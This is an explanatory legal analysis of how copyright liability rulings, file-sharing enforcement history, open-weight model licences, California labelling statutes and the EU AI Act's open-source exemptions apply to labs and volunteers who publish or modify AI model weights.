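Music companies also turned to internet providers. They hired firms to monitor file-sharing networks and report the internet addresses of people exchanging songs. Cox Communications, a provider with millions of subscribers, received at least 163,148 of these reports in two years and cut off 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

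In 2019 a Virginia jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of more than 10,000 works and awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out that award before the Supreme Court heard the case (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). It rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whatever they did online, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement and ordered a new decision on damages.

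The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026, which left nothing of the verdict. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
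- **Tailoring.** The provider supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one that is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Knowing which subscribers are infringing is not enough to make a provider liable. Cox had never promoted copying, and had discouraged it a little by sending warnings. Internet access also has lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have allowed other forms of liability from the general law, such as aiding and abetting. She argued that *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for them and that the majority had ruled them out without a meaningful explanation. A 1998 statute shields internet providers from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor was concerned that providers who face no realistic risk of liability would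 have little reason to meet those conditions. Thomas replied that the statute creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

Cox makes parts of the older cases doubtful. The finding of contributory liability against Napster rested on knowledge and a failure to act, which are not enough under Cox. Napster would probably still be vicariously liable, because it could block its users and the free music attracted them. Aimster's tutorial might count as inducement. Its encryption alone would matter much less, because a court has less reason to care whether Aimster avoided knowledge if knowledge is no longer sufficient for liability.

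At least one trial judge has read Cox more narrowly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's case against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The judge let the claims proceed and distinguished Cox because the defendant there had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reading is hard to reconcile with Thomas's two routes, since ignoring a notice neither encourages copying nor removes a platform's lawful uses. The judge was only deciding whether the claims could proceed, so an appeals court may yet reject the distinction.

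### Three kinds of release

Cox was about internet access, so applying its rule to published weights takes some inference. Suppose the lab and the volunteer in the example work on image models, and a user at home makes an infringing copy of an illustrator's picture.

#### A general model

The lab publishes a model that can draw almost anything, without encouraging anyone to copy. Under Cox, the lab should not be contributorily liable for the user's picture, even if it expected some users to infringe. It should not be vicariously liable either, because it cannot supervise the user and earns nothing from the copying.

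Lawsuits against hosting operators support this conclusion, but mostly because copyright owners have stopped contesting it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped its claim in June, and that music publishers had already dropped their secondary liability claims against Anthropic. In August, Judge Stein dismissed claims by the *Times* and the *Daily News* that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. The newspapers had agreed to the dismissal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), so Stein did not have to decide a contested argument. OpenAI also hosts ChatGPT and can see what people ask it for, which gives a copyright owner a stronger basis for a claim than offering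 software for download does.

In a case that is still going on, Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, which released the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. They claim, among other things, that Stability induced infringement by distributing the model. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that Stability argued this was really a direct infringement claim. Judge Orrick disagreed, because the answer depended on how the model works, and he let the claim proceed.

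That was before Cox, and the artists will now have to persuade a court that there was an intent for users to infringe. They have relied on a statement by Stability's then chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The statement reads more like a boast about the technology than an invitation to copy, though a jury could see it differently. The hearing on whether the case needs a trial is set for 17 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026).

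#### A model advertised for copying a named artist

If the lab advertises the same model as a way to get a living illustrator's pictures without paying for them, that is inducement of the kind *Grokster* describes, and *Cox* kept that rule. The model's many lawful uses would not protect the lab from liability, because the lawful uses of Grokster's software did not protect Grokster.

The wording of the advertisement matters because copyright protects an artist's pictures but not a general style. An advertisement that offers pictures "in the style of" the illustrator might only promote lawful imitation. The illustrator would still have to prove that at least one user had copied a protected work, which could be difficult with self-hosting unless the user published the result.

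Courts have yet to settle how explicit the encouragement must be for an AI model. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which hosts an image generator. In August 2026 the studios argued that Cox does not bar claims of intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney replied that they had shown nothing like the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement the law requires (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

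#### A model modified for one unlawful purpose

The volunteer now trains the lab's model further so that it reproduces one illustrator's books page by page, and publishes the new version. The obvious argument for holding the volunteer liable is that this version is tailored to infringement.

The test is hard to apply to a modified model because the model usually keeps most of its original abilities. If the volunteer's version can still draw a cat or a company logo, it has lawful uses, and the test is based on what a product can do. The result then depends largely on whether a court looks at the whole model or only at what the volunteer added.

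A May 2026 ruling suggests that a court may judge an added part of a tool separately from the rest. A group of authors alleged that the chip company NVIDIA gave customers scripts, which are small programs, for downloading and preparing a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts belonged to a general toolkit for building AI models. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the judge examined the scripts separately and let the claim proceed because they allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also found the authors' inducement claim plausible without any advertising, because developing and distributing such code could itself induce infringement.

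If the volunteer published only a small add-on file that other people combine with the lab's model, that file would resemble NVIDIA's scripts quite closely. A complete modified model is a harder case. But the judge in *Nazemian* assumed the authors' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. He also dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to try again, because the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but not that it could stop customers from infringing.

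None of this makes the lab liable for the volunteer's version, because the lab published a model with many uses and the volunteer narrowed them. To be liable, the lab would need to have encouraged that modification, for example by publishing instructions for it.

### Why the rule does not decide other kinds of case

Cox concerns copyright, so it does not settle whether the volunteer would be liable for a model trained to write convincing threats or break into computers.

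Thomas's reasoning depended on the Copyright Act. He argued that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it usually says so, and that because it had not done so in that Act, the Court should not go beyond its own precedents. By contrast, the Patent Act makes people liable if they actively induce infringement, and federal criminal law punishes people who aid or abet a crime. A prosecutor would have to meet the criminal test, which depends on the helper's own state of mind. Under that test, a tool's lawful uses are not by themselves a defense.

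Even fields as closely related as copyright and trademark law have different rules. In *Sony*, a copyright case, the majority refused to borrow the trademark test, under which a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying a merchant it knows is mislabelling the goods. Cox, which kept serving subscribers after thousands of infringement notices, would have faced a greater risk of liability under a test like that.

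Cox is even less applicable to injury cases. The patient in the example, whose allergy the summary left out, does not need to prove that the lab wanted anyone to be hurt. A negligence claim depends on whether the lab took reasonable care, so a lab with a complete defence under Cox could still lose.

### Suing the people who shared files

In April 2003 a trial court ruled that Grokster and StreamCast were not liable for distributing the current versions of their programs. The Supreme Court reversed that result two years later. In the meantime, the record companies pursued the users, which the studios had avoided doing in *Sony*.

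The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced the first 261 lawsuits in September 2003. Its investigators used the same file-sharing programs as everyone else to find computers offering popular songs, and noted each computer's internet protocol (IP) address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Because the address did not include the account holder's name, the record companies then had to ask the internet provider for it.

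At first the record companies sought names through a quick procedure that did not require a lawsuit. Verizon, a large internet provider, resisted, and in December 2003 a federal appeals court decided that the procedure did not apply to companies that only carried the data. The record companies then sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges to order the providers to identify them. Once they had a name, they usually offered to settle for a few thousand dollars.

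Hardly any of the people sued for sharing music went to trial. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, from Minnesota, was tried three times over 24 songs. Juries awarded the record companies $222,000 in 2007, $1.92 million in 2009 and $1.5 million in 2010. The trial judge considered the later awards far too high and reduced each to $54,000, but in 2012 an appeals court reinstated the original $222,000, or $9,250 a song. Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, admitted sharing music, and in 2009 a jury ordered him to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. The judge cut the award to a tenth, but the appeals courts eventually restored the full amount.

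Such large awards were possible because American copyright law allows damages without proof of loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2008 that the industry was giving up its mass lawsuits after suing about 35,000 people, a small proportion of file sharers. If 20 million Americans shared music during those five years, which is probably a low estimate, the chance of being sued was less than one in 500. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the average cost to a file sharer was about $7.

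People overestimate small risks that they read about in the newspaper, so the lawsuits may have frightened more people than that figure suggests. The Pew Internet & American Life Project asked American internet users by phone whether they downloaded music. In the spring of 2003, 29% said yes, and at the end of the year 14% did. Some of the drop presumably came from people who still downloaded music but no longer admitted it.

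*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2006) avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 file sharers actually offered on a network. Sharing fell after the legal threats, though plenty of music remained available, and people who offered large numbers of songs reacted differently from those who offered few. This is the better evidence, and it suggests that the campaign changed the behaviour of many individuals without making songs much harder to find, since a user needs only one remaining copy.

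### France's warning system

France tried warnings instead of enormous damages. In 2009 it created an authority known as HADOPI to deal with people who shared files. Copyright owners' agents collected IP addresses from file-sharing networks, and the authority asked internet providers for the account holders' names. It emailed the account holder after the first report and sent a registered letter if there was another within six months. After a third report, it could refer the case to a prosecutor.

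The original law would have let the authority cut off people's internet access. The Constitutional Council struck down that power in June 2009, ruling that only a judge should be able to impose such a penalty. Parliament then gave the power to the courts, and in 2013 the government abolished disconnection for this offence, leaving a fine of up to €1,500.

The offence was failing to secure one's internet connection against infringement. This helped with a weakness in the evidence, because an IP address identifies an account but not the person using it. In 2012 a court fined a man €150 even though his wife said she had downloaded the songs. A similar duty for self-hosted AI would make a computer's owner responsible for any model run on it, but someone would still have to find out that the model had been run.

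HADOPI sent more than ten million warnings in its first decade. French press reports in 2020 said it had cost the public about €82 million and led to about €87,000 in fines. The fines are a poor measure of success because the warnings were meant to change people's behaviour before a case reached court, though it is disputed whether they did.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries. French sales rose by about 22.5% for single songs and 25% for albums relative to those countries. The increase was larger for more heavily pirated genres, as one would expect if France's anti-piracy law had caused it. But sales started to rise in 2009, when the public was hearing about the law, well over a year before the first warning. The publicity may therefore have mattered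 more than the enforcement. A study of one store also cannot show how much copying continued.

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, surveyed French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect. Those who knew more about the law and the alternatives tended to move to sites that HADOPI did not monitor, such as direct download or streaming sites. The survey depended on people being honest about breaking the law. The two studies can both be right if the publicity sent some people to iTunes while more determined users changed their methods.

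Sweden offers a closer test of how people behave when they think they can be identified. From April 2009, copyright owners there could ask a court to make internet providers reveal who was behind an IP address. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) estimates that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effects then largely disappeared, probably because people noticed how little enforcement there was.

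### Running a model leaves no address

All three countries relied on internet providers to match IP addresses to names. This was possible because people who share a file offer it to strangers, who can include investigators. Investigators could therefore see which files a home computer was sharing without searching the home.

The person in the example who runs a model offline offers nothing to anyone. The prompt and the picture stay on the same computer, so an investigator has no address to collect and the internet provider has nothing to match. The repository may have a record of the download, but this shows only that somebody obtained a file that is lawful to have and may have many uses.

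If the user posts the picture online, there is again a record to trace, and the illustrator can pursue whoever posted it by much the same steps as the RIAA used. If the picture stays on the user's computer, the illustrator would probably never learn that there was anyone to sue.

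## Can a licence pass duties to users or disclaim them?

A lab that publishes a model usually attaches a licence disclaiming responsibility for what happens next. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% had an explicit licence. About a fifth also had a use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model. The lab in the example release could use both to try to make the clinic and the person at home responsible for their own conduct.

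### How an open-source licence works

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. Everyone else needs permission, which an open-source licence gives in advance. The MIT licence, one of the shortest, has three paragraphs. The first lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software. The second requires them to keep the copyright notice and the licence text with every copy. The third provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims its authors' liability for damage.

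For years it was unclear what an author could do about someone who took the software and ignored the licence's requirements. The leading American case concerns DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen managed the group of volunteers who wrote it. Matthew Katzer's company sold a rival program that contained some of DecoderPro's files. The company had left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes, all of which the licence required.

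Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for an order to stop the copying. The trial judge refused because he thought Katzer had, at most, broken a contract. In August 2008 the Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. The court distinguished a condition from a mere promise, which lawyers call a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so someone who ignores it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. If someone breaks a mere promise, the permission remains and the author can only sue for breach of contract.

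The court found that Jacobsen's licence contained conditions because it allowed people to change and distribute the files "provided that" they did certain things. Under California contract law, those words usually create a condition.

This mattered because contract law offered Jacobsen very little. Both sides admitted that his loss on a program he gave away might be impossible to calculate. Courts in California also presumed at the time that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, which made it easier to get an order against Katzer. Jacobsen's lawyers said in a filing on the website of his project, JMRI, that no appeals court had interpreted an open-source licence before. The trial judge then refused a preliminary order again, this time because Jacobsen had not proved actual harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

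Two years after *Jacobsen*, the Ninth Circuit limited which licence conditions can be enforced through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the maker of World of Warcraft argued that players infringed its copyright by using bots, which its terms prohibited. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in the licence. Distributing copies without a required notice easily meets this test. Using a model to write threats, in breach of a ban, probably does not, which would leave the lab with a contract claim.

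### What a disclaimer does for the lab

Suppose the clinic has compensated the patient whose allergy the summary left out, and now wants the money back from the lab. The disclaimer helps the lab here, because the clinic took the model on those terms. But the patient never agreed to the licence, so the lab cannot rely on the disclaimer if the patient sues it directly for negligence, although the patient still has to prove the claim.

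Some licences, including Meta's for its Llama models, also contain an indemnity, which requires the user to reimburse the developer for claims by other people. The patient could still sue the lab, and the lab could then try to recover the money from the clinic. The indemnity doesn't remove any duty the lab owes the patient, and it can shift the cost only to someone who accepted the licence and can pay. The person at home may own almost nothing, in which case their indemnity is worth little.

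Even between the lab and the clinic, the law limits what a disclaimer can exclude. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. German law has a similar rule for standard terms. In most American states, a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence allows for such rules by qualifying its disclaimer with the words "unless required by applicable law".

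### Permissive licences, Llama and RAIL

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model. Chae and colleagues found them on 61.4% of the 500 models. Meta and some other developers write their own licences with use restrictions. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are ready-made licences that any developer can attach to a model to restrict its use.

| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Llama community licence | Typical RAIL licence |
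|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Those in Meta's use policy, including "military, warfare" | Those on an attached list, which may include medical advice |
| What redistributors must pass on | Licence text and notices | A copy of the licence and the words "Built with Llama" | The use restrictions, as an "enforceable provision" |
| What the developer can do about a forbidden use | Nothing under the licence | End the licence, after which the user must delete the model | Restrict use "remotely or otherwise" |

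RAIL licences spread quickly after the makers of Stable Diffusion chose one in 2022. That September, only 0.54% of model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, the most common kind of RAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that by January 2024, 24.0% of the repositories that had any licence used a RAIL one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) puts RAIL's share at 12.1% of models, against 61.5% for open-source licences. The three percentages may not have the same base, but RAIL's share seems to have fallen relative to ordinary open-source licences since 2024.

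*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* found clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law in almost all the licences it examined. A ban on breaking the law gives the lab a possible claim of its own against the person who threatens a neighbour, but it adds no new duty for that person, since threats are already a crime.

A developer cannot easily combine a permissive licence with a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba does this with Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. Most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, and Alibaba publishes a usage policy elsewhere without mentioning it on the models' pages. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for the policy. They propose a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. That would be clearer, but the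 result would no longer count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out restrictions on fields of use. (The choice of licence also affects whether a model qualifies for an exemption in the EU AI Act.)

### Is there copyright in weights?

*Jacobsen* helps a lab only if the lab owns a copyright in what it publishes. The lab probably owns one in the code that comes with a model, because programmers wrote that code. Copyright in the weights is more doubtful. American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, a computer sets the values of the weights during training. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many of the terms AI companies rely on are enforceable, and the lack of copyright is one of their main reasons.

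A lab could argue that courts protect object code, which a computer also produces. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights do not clearly reflect anyone's writing. The *Texas Law Review* essay *Shadow Derivatives* describes weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions, so patent law doesn't fit them well either. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights. A lab might have a stronger claim in Britain, where copyright law has a special rule for computer-generated works.

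If copyright does not cover model weights, nobody needs the lab's permission to copy them, and even the duty to keep an MIT notice has no basis in copyright. The disclaimer is less affected, because it can still serve as a warning to users that nobody has promised them a working model.

Weights can also contain other people's copyrighted work, and the lab's licence cannot give permission to use it. Courts disagree about when weights contain such work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts a Munich ruling that a model can reproduce song lyrics in its weights with a London ruling that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court again found infringement, in a case about musical works memorised by models on German servers, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.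 If other courts agree, a German clinic that downloaded a model under a permissive licence could still hold an infringing copy.

### Did the user agree to anything?

Without copyright, a lab has to rely on contract, and a contract needs acceptance. Meta asks people who download Llama from its official pages to give their details and click to accept the terms, which a court would probably treat as agreement. Many other models can be downloaded without clicking to accept terms, and Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The Llama licence also treats use of the model as acceptance, but that is a weak argument against someone who never saw the licence.

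In the example, the clinic and the person at home downloaded the volunteer's version. If the volunteer clicked to accept the lab's terms, that binds only the volunteer. The lab can require the volunteer to pass the terms on, as RAIL licences do. If the volunteer leaves them out, the lab has a claim against the volunteer, who is known only by a pseudonym, and probably has no contract with the clinic or the person at home.

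If copyright covered the weights, the lab could pass duties to users much more easily. Everyone who copied the weights would need the owner's permission, whether or not they had agreed to any terms, and a volunteer who shared them could not pass on more rights than the lab had granted.

### How often the terms get lost

Several studies have measured what happens to licence terms as models pass from one person to another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looked at two million models on Hugging Face and compared the licence labels of modified models with those of the originals. Labels tended to change from restrictive to permissive. The researchers also ranked licences by which ones usually came earlier in a chain of modifications, and seven of the first eight were Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licences. (Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google.)

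In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that each program loaded the model, then compared its licence with the model's using a licence compatibility table. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. When the model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions, only 0.4% of applications had a licence of the same type.

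The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the table used. The same data gave 3.2% with a European Commission table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study, largely because older tables do not handle AI-specific licences well. Applications with permissive licences that used models under AI-specific ones made up 84.9% of the conflicts. Such a mismatch isn't always a breach, because a programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code without claiming that it covers the model. Many programs also download the model's weights from Hugging Face at run time instead of including them, so the programmer may not be redistributing the model. The study is better evidence that users of an application don't see the model's terms than that a third of applications break them.

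In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same research group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) scanned the files of 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent large organisations, only seven had both.

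Even when a model had a complete licence, its copyright notice appeared in the application in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The researchers searched for the exact wording, so they counted a credit in other words as missing. The doubt about programs that only download a model applies here too. The researchers could study only models whose makers had named their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

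Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use a model without the licence text may have no valid permission. That risk seems small when the lab itself chose the label, because the lab would struggle to sue someone for relying on it. Missing text is a bigger problem for use restrictions, since a user who never receives a restriction can hardly have agreed to it.

### Who would sue?

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. According to their paper, they trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but there is no public sign that it sued anyone. Özcan and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that access to the weights matters more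 than the licence's prohibitions.

Meta would have gained little from a lawsuit. It would have needed a court with jurisdiction over the researchers and proof that they had accepted the terms. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and Meta had lost no sale because it gives the model away. An injunction would have had an effect only if a Chinese court was willing to enforce it against the army's own researchers.

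A lab can sue a home user more easily than a foreign army, but it again has no measurable loss when that user uses the model to threaten a neighbour. The neighbour is harmed but is not a party to the licence and usually cannot enforce it. There seems to be no published court decision in any country that enforces a use restriction on an open-weight model.

Licences have had some effect outside court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff publicly explained the removals by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A repository can act on a licence this way without proving a contract or a loss, but removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

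Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse. Their view is persuasive for serious harms, because a criminal law against threats applies to everyone, whether or not they accepted licence terms on a download page.

### California's use of licences

California has tried to combine the two approaches by giving licences a role in a statute. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), known as SB 942, requires makers of AI systems to put a hidden label identifying the maker and the system in the images, video and audio that their systems create. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect the clinic's summaries, but it would apply if the lab and the volunteer worked on image models.

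A volunteer can often remove such labelling from a downloaded model. The California Legislature first addressed this through the licence. A maker with more than a million monthly users had to require its licensees, by contract, to keep the labelling. If the maker learned that a licensee had removed the labelling, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The Attorney General and local government lawyers could ask a court to stop a licensee who kept using it.

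These duties were hard to reconcile with ordinary open-source licences. For example, they would have required a lab that had used Apache 2.0 to revoke a copyright licence whose terms call it "irrevocable".

The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the legislature replaced them with SB 1000 (text at CalMatters, 2026), which took effect on 30 September. A June draft of the bill still required makers to put the labelling duty into their licence terms (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026). The final law only requires them to notify licensees of their legal obligations.

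If a maker knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the maker has 72 hours to revoke the licence or warn the licensee. A licensee who gets a warning must repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report back within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits to doing neither, the maker must tell the Attorney General. The penalty for a violation is $5,000.

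Under SB 1000, a lab that used Apache 2.0 can now comply by sending a warning. The bill also removes some of the weaknesses of a private licence, because the licensee's duty comes from the statute and the state can sue without having suffered a loss. It no longer matters much whether weights are protected by copyright. The bill also drops the million-user threshold, so the volunteer may count as the maker of the modified system and have to label its output directly.

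But a maker has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees, and it has to act only against those it can identify. A hosting operator usually knows its customers, whereas the lab would have to hear about the volunteer's version from somebody else. It is also unclear whether a pseudonym on a repository makes the volunteer "identifiable".

### Revoking a licence to a local copy

A hosting operator that ends a customer's permission can also close the account, which immediately cuts off access to the model. Revoking a licence to downloaded weights changes only the user's legal position. The RAIL clause about restricting use "remotely" has no practical effect on an ordinary weights file, which has no connection to the lab.

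Revocation can still work on people who have something to lose. A company that sells access to the model would probably stop, since its customers and insurers would object to an unlicensed product. The clinic would probably switch to another model if it received a letter. The repository could take down the volunteer's page, which would make new copies harder to find.

People who already have the volunteer's version may keep their permission when the volunteer loses theirs. Under Apache 2.0 and many similar licences, each recipient gets permission for the original material directly from the lab, so the lab would have to revoke each person's permission separately. The lab doesn't have a list of those people, and the person at home could keep using the model for years without learning that the lab had revoked anything.

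## What must the publisher of an open model do under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties directly on whoever publishes a model, so they bind a lab even if nobody accepts its licence. The Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's rules and postponed others.

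The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, such as a file of weights. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot that combines a model with a program for typing questions and reading answers. The lab in the example release publishes a model, and the clinic builds a system when it connects the volunteer's version to its patients' letters. The Act has a separate open-source exemption for each.

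### The exemption for systems

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, prohibited under Article 5 or covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or decide which emergency patients doctors see first.

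The Act's open-source exemption covers very little, because Article 50 still applies to programs that talk to people and programs that generate text, images, audio or video, which is nearly everything people build on a language or image model. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". The maker of an open-source spam filter does benefit, but the Act would have placed little burden on that person without the exemption. The main duty left for such a system is to support AI training for staff.

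### The exemption for models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The lab that developed the model is its provider, even if it uploads the weights to somebody else's repository.

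The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the official text of the basic duties and of the exemption for open models in Article 53(2). Article 54 contains a related exemption from the duty to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a technical file for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
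| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the lab is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must include a way to respect authors who have reserved their rights against text and data mining. Labs that release open models still need this policy and the training summary because, as the European Commission explains, a lab can publish its weights without revealing much about the training data or how it complied with copyright law. A lab can do most of this work before release, so having no control over the copies afterwards does little to hinder compliance.

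A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, so Meta would get no exemption for it, whatever the licence.

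A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Labs plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training finishes. The Commission can therefore learn about a powerful open-weight model while the lab still has the only copy, although notification doesn't give the Commission the power to block publication.

The lab can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field improves. Open-weight labs have some chance with this argument because even their best models trail the closed ones. However, the Commission does not accept risk-reduction measures as a reason to remove a model from the category.

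### Which licences and business models qualify

The Commission's guidelines don't bind labs, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act, so labs have good reason to follow them too.

To qualify for the model exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Under Recital 102 of the Act's preamble, the licence may require credit to the original lab and the same or comparable terms for later copies. MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify. A licence that limits use to research doesn't, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require one above 700 million monthly users, so Meta can't claim the exemption even for its smaller models.

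The restrictions in RAIL licences are harder to classify. The Commission first rejects any restriction on use beyond terms on credit and sharing, but then accepts safety terms for areas where a model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on helping to build weapons would probably be accepted, but a ban on all medical advice is more doubtful because it would also prevent a lot of harmless use. The Open Source Initiative is stricter and accepts neither ban.

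The Commission also describes open-source licensing as a use of copyright. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, that description doesn't fit any model well. Denying every lab the exemption for that reason would be odd, and the Commission gives no sign of wanting to.

A lab loses the exemption if it charges for the model, including indirectly. The Commission gives several examples:

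- The model is free for academics, but businesses have to pay.
- Users must buy support or maintenance to get access.
- The model is available only on the lab's own website, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

A lab that gives away its weights and also sells hosted access should keep the exemption, because people can run the model without paying. Collecting personal data as a condition of access counts as charging, unless the lab needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A lab could therefore lose the exemption if its download form asks for a name and email address and its marketing department also uses them.

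### When a modifier becomes a provider

The volunteer in the example changed the lab's model and published the result. The Act does not specify when such a person becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indication of such a change.

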